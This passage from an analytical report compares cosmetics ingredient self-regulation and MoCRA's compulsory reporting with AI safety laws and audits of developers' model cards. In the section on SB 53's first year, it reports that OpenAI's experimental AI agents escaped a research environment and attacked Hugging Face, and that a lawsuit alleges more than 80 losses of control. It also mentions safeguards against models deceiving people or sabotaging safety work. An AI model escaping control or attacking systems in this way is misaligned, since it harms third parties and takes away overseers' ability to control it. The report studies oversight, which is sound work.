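The EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS) reached the opposite conclusion. After the committee's 2013 opinion, the EU banned MI in leave-on cosmetics and later cut the limit for rinse-off products to 15 ppm. The SCCS's *Opinion on Methylisothiazolinone (MI) (P94) sensitisation only* (2015) found that the evidence did not support the safety of rinse-off products at 100 ppm or even 50 ppm. The committee also objected to the industry's quantitative risk assessment model, as The Rose Sheet's *European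 Scientific Committee Not Budging On Recommended MI Restrictions* reported. The two bodies therefore disagreed about whether to trust this method, as well as about how cautious to be.

The medical data partly support the European position. *Contact Allergy*, a review of emerging allergens, reported that the share of European patients with MI allergy fell from 5.97% in 2015 to 2.96% in 2017. Dermatologists tested these patients because they had skin problems, so the rate in the whole population is lower. Some of the fall came before the full restrictions took effect, because companies had begun to withdraw MI in advance. A scientific opinion can apparently change what companies do when they expect a law to follow.

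The difference in MI allergy rates between North America and Europe is less conclusive evidence for restrictions than it looks, because at least part of it is older than the EU's limits. In *Prevalence of Contact Allergy to Isothiazolinones in Dermatitis Patients*, Isufi, Karimian and colleagues (2026) pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found MI allergy in 10.30% of patients in North America and 5.20% in Europe. They took this as a sign that timely restrictions work. But *Contact Allergy*, a review of clinical problems, gave a North American rate of 10.9% for 2013 and 2014, before the EU's limits could have had much effect.

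In an experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cited, nine people who were already allergic to MI used a liquid soap containing 50 ppm of it five times a day, and seven developed dermatitis. The Panel calls twice that concentration safe in rinse-off products. Its limit may still keep most people from becoming allergic, but it does not protect those who already are. Pedersen and colleagues suspected that even 15 ppm may be too high.

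Campaigners asked CIR to reconsider, and it declined to move towards a ban. Citeline's *CIR Defends Preservative Stance* described CIR as opposing "further depletion" of the industry's preservatives and preferring to let formulators manage the risk. The concern is reasonable, since products need some preservative, and companies that give up one allergen may replace it with another. But a shortage of alternatives is a reason to accept a risk and doesn't affect how large the risk is. If the shortage influenced the Panel, readers can't tell that from the word "safe".

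The two sides have also disagreed about methyldibromo glutaronitrile, another preservative. The EU banned it over allergies, while the Panel reaffirmed that it was safe at low concentrations, according to The Rose Sheet's *CIR Differs With Overseas Counterpart On Preservative MDGN, Banned In EU*. From these two disputes, the Panel seems more tolerant than its European counterpart of the risk of allergy from preservatives. But two well-known disputes are not a fair sample, and a proper test would count how often the Panel was more permissive across a random set of ingredients that both bodies had reviewed. These disputes are also weak evidence about the other 4,600 or so ingredients the Panel has passed, or about slower harms such as cancer, which patch tests can't detect.

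### Who funds the Panel and who appoints it

If the Panel is lenient, the trade association's funding is an obvious possible cause. The association's president also chairs the steering committee, which chooses the Panel's members and chair and appoints CIR's director. The committee has three industry members, three outside members (a dermatologist, a toxicologist and a consumer representative) and the Panel's chair. Since the committee chose that chair, the Panel's independence from the industry partly depends on someone whom an industry-led committee appointed.

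The Panel also depends on the industry for information. Companies volunteer their unpublished studies, and nothing obliges them to send in the unflattering ones. (Outside testers of AI models face a similar problem, because developers control their access.)

The case that the Panel is independent rests mostly on its procedures. Panel members cannot have any financial involvement with the industry and must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the FDA's advisers. Scientific and medical societies make most of the nominations. The steering committee has no say in the verdicts, and the FDA, the Consumer Federation of America and the trade association each send a representative who can speak but not vote. Bergfeld told the Senate that meetings were open, that transcripts were free to download and that anonymous reviewers checked every final report. She also supported giving the FDA more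 authority and money, which someone trying to protect the industry from regulation would be unlikely to do.

Outsiders make use of this openness. Women's Voices for the Earth, a campaign group that calls itself CIR's "watchdog", complained that the 2020 decision on MI was "not in the interest of public health". But Citeline's *CIR ‘Watchdog’ Women’s Voices For The Earth To Remain On Guard* found signs that CIR was working as an open forum in other assessments the group discussed.

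These safeguards make it hard to hide a bad argument, since anyone can read the studies behind a verdict. They are a weaker check on who is chosen for the Panel. A committee could pick honest experts who happen to have a high tolerance for risk, and none of them would have a conflict of interest to disclose.

In 1995, John Bailey, then head of the FDA's cosmetics division, said that part of the incentive for the industry's self-regulation was "to avoid increased regulatory authority". He added that without CIR nobody would be examining individual ingredients systematically. By the time EWG quoted both remarks in its 2007 letter to the FDA, Bailey was the trade association's executive vice president for science. By 2017, the holder of that post also sat on CIR's steering committee.

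### What companies did with the verdicts

The same EWG letter is the best available evidence on whether companies followed the Panel's advice. EWG compared the ingredient lists of 23,206 products with the Panel's verdicts. It found that 361 products (1.6%) were unsafe when used as directed, according to the Panel's conclusions, and that 1,331 (5.7%) contained an ingredient for which the Panel had insufficient data. Some products are counted in more than one row of the table below.

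| The Panel's verdict on an ingredient | Products that did not fit it | Most common ingredient involved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in any cosmetic | 1 | Hydroxyanisole |
| Unsafe on damaged skin | 155 | Ceteareth-20 |
| Unsafe in aerosols | 110 | DMDM hydantoin |
| Unsafe in leave-on products | 81 | Ethanolamine |
| Unsafe on infants' skin | 13 | Sodium borate |
| Safe only for brief use followed by rinsing | 12 | Potassium persulfate |
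| Avoid skin contact | 2 | Two methacrylates |
| Insufficient data | 1,331 | SD alcohol 40 |

EWG's summary gave a larger number, 447 products that "industry safety panels" had found unsafe. Of these, 86 had ingredients deemed unsafe for every use, but nearly all of the 86 were counted because of the International Fragrance Association's rules. Only one product in the database contained an ingredient that the Panel had rejected outright.

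EWG concluded that the industry "routinely fails" to follow its own panel, which is strong wording for breaches in 1.6% of products. But the 1.6% figure makes compliance look better than it was, because most of the 23,206 products contained nothing that the Panel had restricted. A compliance rate should count only the products with a restricted ingredient, and EWG did not report how many there were. The largest group of breaches, for damaged skin, also depends on a judgement about which products people put on damaged skin.

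The gap between the top and bottom rows is still suggestive. Companies had almost entirely avoided ingredients with an "unsafe" verdict, perhaps because few of them wanted those ingredients anyway. They were much less likely to avoid ingredients with a verdict of insufficient data. Two ingredients with that verdict, marigold extract and SD alcohol 40 (a denatured alcohol), were in 250 and 364 products. A voluntary system seems weakest when data are missing, because a company can choose not to do the study.

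EWG worked from labels, which do not give concentrations, so it could not check limits such as 100 ppm. In Denmark, Pedersen and colleagues had a laboratory analyse 25 soaps and shampoos that listed MI or the MCI/MI mixture, and two were clearly over the legal limit of 15 ppm. So some companies break binding limits too. Even so, only 8 of 10,263 products in a Danish consumer database listed MI without MCI, compared with 60 of 1,795 in a survey from 2013.

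In June 2004, EWG petitioned the FDA to take products with allegedly unsafe ingredients off the market. The agency refused because EWG had not supplied enough data for it to evaluate their safety, according to The Rose Sheet's *EWG Petition Denied By FDA; Group Seeks Dialogue With CTFA*. The FDA could not get those data from the companies either. The industry replied in 2005 that companies had already substantiated the safety of everything they sold. If that was right, a company could disregard a verdict of insufficient data because it had its own unpublished tests.

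In its 2007 letter, EWG also asked the FDA to state whether it would consider a cosmetic safe if the product went against the Panel's recommendations. If the FDA had said no, the Panel's verdicts would have gained some legal weight without a new act of Congress.

### Formaldehyde in hair straighteners

The Panel sometimes rules firmly against a product already on the market. In 2011 it reopened its review of formaldehyde after salon workers and customers reported serious reactions to Brazilian-style hair straighteners. These contain methylene glycol, the form that formaldehyde mostly takes in water, and they give off formaldehyde gas when a stylist applies a hot iron. Levels of the gas around stylists and customers sometimes exceeded workplace limits, even in salons that had tried to improve ventilation. The Panel concluded that formaldehyde and methylene glycol were unsafe in hair straighteners.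 It continued to allow small amounts of formaldehyde as a preservative, though not in aerosols.

The verdict could not take the straighteners off the market, and the FDA did not do so either. In October 2023 the agency announced a plan to propose a ban on formaldehyde in them, which some headlines reported as a ban. In KFF Health News' *FDA’s Plan to Ban Hair Relaxer Chemical Called Too Little, Too Late*, the toxicologist Linda Birnbaum called it "mind-blowing" that hair products could still contain the chemical, a dozen years after a federal agency classified it as a human carcinogen.

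The FDA planned to publish the proposal in April 2024 but missed that date (Michigan Public, 2024). It moved the target to July, according to Citeline's *Formaldehyde Hair-Smoothing Ban Still ‘High Priority’ For US FDA*, then to September and later to March 2025. Covington (2024), a law firm, called such dates "aspirational" and noted that the FDA often misses them. The next target was December 2025. After the FDA missed that date too, a spokesperson said the rule "continues to remain a priority", according to Howard, in *FDA misses another deadline on proposed ban on formaldehyde in hair-straightening products*.

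California acted sooner, banning formaldehyde in personal care products from January 2025 (EWG, *FDA deadline to ban formaldehyde in hair straighteners looms*, 2025). The FDA can now also order cosmetics recalls, and it finalised guidance on them in October 2026 (Ritter, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Mandatory Cosmetic Recalls*, 2026).

In July 2026 the federal government's regulatory agenda listed November 2026 as the new target for the formaldehyde proposal, according to ChemRadar's *US FDA 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). That is 15 years after the Panel's verdict, long enough for the ingredient's next scheduled review to come due. The FDA would still have to take public comment before making a proposal final, and the proposal would cover only hair products that people heat.

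## What changed when reporting became compulsory, in cosmetics and in AI

Between 1972 and March 2023, cosmetics companies could choose whether to register their factories and file their ingredient lists with the FDA. MoCRA made both compulsory. The FDA kept counts before and after, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much the voluntary programme had missed. Similarly, in January 2026 California began to require safety documents that the leading frontier AI developers had been publishing by choice, but the effect of that law is much harder to judge.

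### What MoCRA requires

Congress enacted MoCRA on 29 December 2022, and the FDA began enforcing its registration and listing requirements on 1 July 2024. Companies now have four main duties.

- They must register each factory and renew the registration every two years.
- They must list each product they sell, with its ingredients, and update the list every year.
- They must keep records that adequately support the safety of each product.
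- They must report serious adverse events, meaning serious harm associated with a product.

The harms that fall under the last duty, as defined in the Government Accountability Office's *Cosmetic Safety* (2023), include not only deaths, hospital stays and birth defects but also infections, significant hair loss and serious, persistent rashes.

The FDA also gained the power to order recalls and to suspend a factory's registration, which makes it illegal to sell that factory's cosmetics in the United States. It can ask for a company's safety records too, but only when it reasonably believes that a product or ingredient is adulterated and could seriously harm people, so it can't routinely collect every company's tests.

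MoCRA did not add premarket approval. The FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products* states that a listing number does not mean FDA approval. The agency does not issue certificates of compliance, and companies do not have to report how much of each ingredient a product contains. Certain small businesses do not have to register or list their products unless they make higher-risk products, such as injected products or those that regularly touch the membranes of the eye.

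### How much the voluntary programme had missed

When the voluntary programme closed, it had 5,176 active factory registrations and 35,102 active products on file, according to FDA's *Cosmetic Registration Reports*. Counts under compulsory reporting quickly passed both figures and have kept rising. Dividing the old totals by the new ones gives the share of factories and products that companies had reported voluntarily.

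| Date of the compulsory count | Facilities | Product listings | Voluntary share of facilities | Voluntary share of listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | not given | 430,134 | not given | 8.2% |
| January 2025 | 9,528 | 589,762 | 54% | 6.0% |
| About three years after the act | over 15,000 | over 1 million | under 35% | under 3.5% |
| June 2026 | 16,398 | 1,298,361 | 32% | 2.7% |

The January 2025 figures come from Mondaq. The figures in the third row come from Kozlowski, the FDA's chief scientist, in *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health*.

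The voluntary share of listings fell by two-thirds between the first row and the last because the total number of listings roughly tripled while the numerator stayed at 35,102. The American cosmetics market did not grow that much in those 22 months, so most of the increase is probably companies complying late. If so, the early counts made the voluntary programme look better than it was.

The later counts may make the voluntary programme look worse than it was. A discontinued product presumably stays on the new list until its maker removes it, and companies discontinue cosmetics often. Over the life of the voluntary programme, they marked 134,082 formulations as discontinued, nearly four times as many as were on file at the end. The two programmes may also count different things. The old one collected formulations, whereas the new one requires each company whose name is on a label to list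 the product separately, so two shops selling the same lotion under their own names would probably both list it.

Products launched since 2023 also inflate the gap, because nobody could have filed them under the old programme, but they can't explain much of it. Mintel, a market research company, recorded about 20,000 cosmetic launches in the United States in the year to July 2024. Even if the real number was several times higher, new products would account for only a minority of the 1.26 million extra listings. The small-business exemption makes the gap smaller, because exempt products are missing from the new total.

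Even on the fairly pessimistic assumption that half of the June 2026 listings were duplicates or discontinued products, the voluntary programme would have covered only 5.4% of the market. The figure of about a third of facilities is plausible, since PBS had reported that about a third of companies took part.

A third of the factories had registered, but companies had filed only about one product in thirty. Counting participants therefore made the programme look about ten times as complete as counting products did. The 2,336 companies that filed any formulations averaged 15 each, so many of them may have filed only part of their range. The same could happen in AI, because a developer that takes part in outside testing need not submit every model. Anthropic, for example, reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

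The low coverage was also easy to overlook. The FDA stated in its monthly reports that they did not show the whole market. Yet in December 2023 GAO told Congress, citing FDA data, that "tens of thousands" of cosmetic products and formulations had been on the market in 2022. By August 2024, companies had listed 430,134.

### Whether the volunteered products were typical

A 3% sample can still be useful if it resembles the rest, and the FDA's count of PFAS (synthetic fluorine compounds) offers a way to check. For its *Report on the Use of PFAS in Cosmetic Products and Associated Risks* (2025), the agency searched the industry's ingredient dictionary for names containing "fluoro" and ended up with 177 PFAS. It then looked for all 177 in both the old filings and the new listings.

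PFAS were in 1.71% of the products companies had filed voluntarily and in 0.41% of those in the compulsory listings. So the voluntary data overstated how common these chemicals were by a factor of four, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies had been hiding them. The voluntary data still missed most of the products containing PFAS, because it included only 570 of them and the compulsory listings included 1,744.

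Part of the difference comes from real changes in the products. Eleven states have banned intentionally added PFAS in cosmetics, and the first ban took effect in January 2025. The FDA wrote to nine companies that had reported using PFAS, and five replied. Two had reformulated their products, one had stopped using PFAS because of California's ban, and two were working on it. Perfluorohexylethyl triethoxysilane, the most common PFAS in the old filings, appeared in 172 products in those filings but only 124 in the much larger set of listings, though some of the 172 may have been outdated entries.

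Of the 51 PFAS in the compulsory listings, 23 were missing from the voluntary data. Five of those 23 were common enough for the FDA to review. The Panel had set its priorities using the same voluntary filings.

### Six verdicts out of 25

The FDA reviewed the 25 PFAS found in ten or more products, which together made up 96% of PFAS uses. For each one, it looked for existing assessments by bodies such as the Panel and the European committee, searched the scientific literature, and consulted a public European chemicals database. Where the data allowed, it compared the dose that caused no harm in studies with the dose a user would absorb. If the first is at least 100 times the second, the risk is generally considered low.

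The data were too poor to draw any conclusion about 19 of the 25. Five were of low concern in their intended uses. One, perfluorohexylethyl triethoxysilane, raised a potential concern in body lotion at the highest concentration in use.

Six of the 25 substances, or 24%, have a verdict. They account for a larger share of the uses, 41%, because one of them is PTFE, the polymer best known as Teflon, which was in 490 products.

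The FDA learned from compulsory listing which substances to look at, but the listings could not supply the missing toxicology data and did not include concentrations. The agency had to piece the concentrations together from suppliers' brochures, published papers, the five companies that answered its letter and, for PTFE, a Panel assessment that used the trade association's survey. The government's review therefore still depended on the voluntary system for some of its data, even under a compulsory law.

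Companies that sell products containing the 19 undetermined substances must now hold records that adequately support the safety of those products. The FDA worked almost entirely from public sources, and it can demand the companies' records only if it already has a reason to suspect serious harm. The records may contain good studies that the agency hasn't seen. If they don't, it is hard to see what evidence supports the products' safety.

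### More reports of harm

The FDA's third before-and-after figure is for injuries. Kozlowski said that the number of adverse events industry reported to the FDA more than tripled after MoCRA took effect, and that the earlier number was low because reporting had been voluntary.

That explanation is likely, since there is no sign that cosmetics became three times as harmful. If the true number of injuries stayed the same, companies had been voluntarily reporting less than a third of what they report now. Their reports probably covered an even smaller share of all injuries, because a company can report only the injuries it hears about. But the increase is a weaker measurement than the listings, because Kozlowski gave a ratio without the underlying numbers and the law's publicity may have prompted more customers to complain.

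More reports give the FDA a better chance of noticing a dangerous product, but they do not mean that products are safer. The FDA has since put the reports on a public dashboard, so outsiders can check them too.

### The rules that did not arrive

The duties MoCRA placed on companies took effect within about 18 months. The further rules it required the FDA to write have fared worse. Congress told the agency to set a standard test for asbestos in cosmetics that contain talc, a mineral that asbestos can contaminate. In December 2024 the FDA proposed requiring manufacturers to test either their talc or their finished products and to keep records. Under the proposal, any asbestos would make a product illegal to sell.

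The agency dropped the proposal eleven months later. FDA's *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products; Withdrawal* (2025) cited some of the 49 comments the agency had received. Some commenters objected that the rule would also cover drugs containing talc, others that its definition of asbestos differed from those of other federal agencies, and others that the FDA might lack the authority to ban any trace of asbestos. These objections are reasonable, but an agency can usually meet such objections by revising a rule. The FDA promised a new proposal, as the law requires. According to *FDA Withdraws “Standardized” Asbestos Testing Proposal for Talc-Containing Cosmetics* (2025), campaign groups feared that the withdrawal would weaken or even end the testing requirement.

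Other rules were also slow. MoCRA gave the FDA deadlines that ran to December 2025. On manufacturing standards, Kozlowski's list of what the agency had achieved in three years includes only a listening session, and the list includes no rule on labelling fragrance allergens. GAO had warned in 2023 that the FDA had no implementation plan and no plan for the staff it would need. Kozlowski noted that the agency had done the work mostly with existing resources.

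### What the AI laws compel

No US federal law requires AI developers to test or report on their models, and a broad AI bill is still before Congress. Three states have acted instead. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models.

| Law | Who it applies to | What it compels | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
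| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Registration, a published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Technical documentation; for the most powerful, testing and reports of serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

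California's law is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results, according to the National Law Review.

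SB 53 compels disclosure but does not specify which assessments to run, so it leaves the testing largely to the developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state also does not certify models before release, as Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* pointed out. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty for a breach at $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

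New York's law also requires disclosure but not testing. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has opened a register of large developers, similar to MoCRA's registration of factories. Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly outside audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could help where disclosure falls short, because an outsider would check whether the developer's published account is true.

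The European law is the only one of the four that requires testing outright. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also tell the European Commission when a model meets the threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of these models, which is the closest thing in AI law to MoCRA's product listings. The Act does not require approval before release.

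AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a related case for SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Regulating early may entrench bad rules and waiting may be dangerous, so the state lets companies design their own precautions, makes them publish these, and tries to check them. On that view, SB 53 should be judged partly by the evidence it has produced.

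### The first year of SB 53

The evidence so far is thin. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) accepts that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says reporting became compulsory because some of them reported inconsistently and insufficiently. The number of published frameworks may therefore not have risen much, but a company can now face a penalty for breaking its own.

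The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework then required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

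OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy, so it had relied on proxies and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project's founder called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves, which is that a developer that fears penalties has a reason to write vague promises because they are harder to break.

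In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Yet California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

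The likely reason is how the act defines a critical safety incident. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the definition includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The act also covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but the state evidently did not think this category applied. A cyberattack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can therefore go unreported, even if the developer lost control of its own software for days.

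MoCRA sets a much lower threshold for reporting, because a serious, persistent rash from a shampoo is enough to require a report. Cosmetics injuries are more familiar than AI failures, so a regulator learns less from each one. If anything, the case for a low threshold is stronger in AI, where a near miss may be the only warning before something worse.

California instead pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws. The Attorney General subpoenaed the company in September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued it in November for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It alleges that other attacks reached foreign government databases of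 health information and OpenAI's own critical systems.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep working with the Attorney General. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents. Whether or not it refused, the figure of 80 came from an investigation, not through SB 53's reporting system.

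### What a comparable AI figure would need

No AI law has yet produced counts like the FDA's. For cosmetics, the FDA had published a total under the voluntary programme and could compare it with a compulsory total for roughly the same thing. Nobody kept an equivalent public register of frontier models or their failures before 2026. Developers now confidentially send California incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

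The 80 losses of control are the closest equivalent to an adverse event count, but they come from one company, and there is no figure for how many it would have disclosed without a subpoena. If other developers have had as many, as OpenAI's reply might suggest, nobody outside those companies can calculate the total.

Better figures may come soon. The European list of models with systemic risk and New York's register of developers could both serve as denominators if they are complete. SB 53 also requires the emergency services office to publish anonymised information on reported incidents every year from January 2027, but a low count would not necessarily mean few losses of control. If the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, most of the other losses of control at OpenAI probably did too, and the state could truthfully report almost no critical incidents for 2026.

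## Audits of developers' documents: how many AI models have published safety evaluations

There is no official register of AI models, so researchers have counted published safety evaluations from the developers' own documents. They choose a set of models, collect the system cards, mark which topics each card covers, and divide the count for each topic by the number of models. Several teams have done this since late 2025, with samples ranging from 14 image and video generators to 5,816 models.

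These audits measure what developers publish, so a developer that ran twenty tests and published none gets the same score as one that ran no tests. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a small audit of image and video generators and warns readers not to treat missing documents as missing safeguards. Grist made a similar mistake with the 11% figure for cosmetics.

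The counts can also be too high, because a card can mention a danger that the developer never tested for. The size of this error depends on how a study codes the cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched cards for words from a US government list of AI risks. A word search is quick and repeatable, but it can't separate a test result from a general warning. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated each topic in a card as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used a scale from 0 to 3, on which 1 is a vague mention, 2 is a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 is enough detail for a reader to interpret the result, whether or not the test was a good one.

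### Whether a card exists and covers safety

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of the 500, 498 had a model card, but only 376 (75%) had a card with any safety-specific content.

Image and video generators do worse. Kale and colleagues checked 14 that appeared on popular leaderboards, and five had no public card: Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika, Luma and Runway's Gen 4.5. Coverage is therefore 64% at the easiest step, publishing a card. The sample is so small that one more card would raise the figure by seven points, but none of the five products is obscure.

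Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, so they could measure what the cards contained but not how many models had one. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% had a section on safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. A chart caption in the paper describes safety-critical categories as "often" below 50%, but the only category with a stated figure that low is interpretability, at about 20%. Interpretability concerns how well people can explain a model's workings and is not a safety test in the usual sense, so 65% is the better figure to quote.

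The same team also had three language models read the public documentation of 50 AI models and score it by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. Topics that mattered more for safety were worth more points. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations and 58% for child safety evaluations. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80% overall, while most developers scored below 60%.

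### Whether the developer reports a test for a particular danger

A general safety section is easier to write than a report of a test for a specific danger, such as whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. Of the cards for the 500 open-weight models, 256 (51%) contained a word related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. At most about that many could have reported a test for these hazards, and the true number is probably much lower, because Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consisted of broad disclaimers with no test procedure or observed failures.

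Kale and colleagues found published evaluations of sexual content for three of their 14 generators (21%): OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Sora and Sora 2. Only the two Sora models (14%) had anything published on child sexual abuse material. The law may explain part of this gap. Generating such material is illegal in the United States, even to find out whether a model can produce it, so developers either test substitute concepts or skip the test.

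Coverage is also low for AI agents, products that use a model to carry out tasks with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, and only four (13%) had safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety fields (eight per agent).

However, nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards. If a card for the underlying model counts as covering the agent, coverage rises from 13% to nearly 100%. This is the AI equivalent of read-across, but the assumption that test results carry over is weaker here than it was for a group of 66 polyurethanes, because an agent has tools and permissions that the model may not have had when its developer tested it.

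The newest comparison of the leading companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. One set of grades covers the tests that companies had run on their current flagship models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, having published little or nothing for the experts to assess.

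Five of the nine companies had published enough to earn a passing grade, though one expert found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on whether its model could do AI research. Mamirov and colleagues had given xAI one of their highest scores. The two results are compatible because Mamirov and colleagues measured whether topics were present, while the other team judged what the company had done about them.

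Like EWG, the institute grades an industry whose conduct it wants to change. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. That indicator affects the overall grades but not the risk assessment grades, so the overall grades are less useful for measuring coverage.

None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, researchers give some people the AI and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well each group does at a dangerous task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic described a trial on bioweapons planning in its report on Claude 4. A company can therefore have run a demanding test on one model but not on its later ones, which a count of companies would not show.

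### Whether an outsider could judge the test

A reported score is of limited use if readers can't tell how the developer got it. McCaslin and colleagues worked with 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies to write STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has six headings for the information developers should report.

- Relevance: which danger the test bears on, and what result would rule that danger in or out.
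- Construction and scoring: how many questions the test has, and who or what graded the answers.
- Elicitation: which exact version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to bring out its full ability.
- Performance: average scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison.
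- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how long staff had to study the results before release.

Such details matter because a developer that tests its model only with safeguards on may get a reassuring score that no longer applies once somebody finds a way around them. Changes to a test matter too. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who don't know about the change could compare the score with results from the multiple-choice version.

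For details that would help people misuse a model, STREAM suggests that the developer show them to a third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a poor test can meet it if the developer describes the test fully.

STREAM is a checklist and does not produce a coverage figure. The largest similar count is in *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. *Evaluation Cards* checked whether each result came with the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these were just the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting.

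This check is harsh, because a reader can learn something from a score without knowing the temperature. But it is far easier to pass than STREAM, and most results still failed. The collection covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the 3.5% is not a figure for danger tests specifically. Across 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none.

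Reuel and colleagues found a similar gap in reporting on social impacts, which include bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 post-release sources, mostly by outsiders. On the 0 to 3 scale, developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of the gap probably arises because a developer's report scored 0 on any topic it left out, whereas the team found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic.

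This audit's ranking of companies is very different from the *AI Safety Index*'s. Google averaged 1.30, DeepSeek 0.77, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, whereas Anthropic leads the index and DeepSeek is second from last. A company may report thoroughly on weapons and hardly at all on carbon emissions, so a coverage figure for AI needs a stated set of harms as well as models.

Reporting on some of these topics has declined. Developers commonly included environmental impacts in earlier reports but mostly stopped after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that the obstacle is not technical. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that the subject had become touchy and that companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product or regulation requires them.

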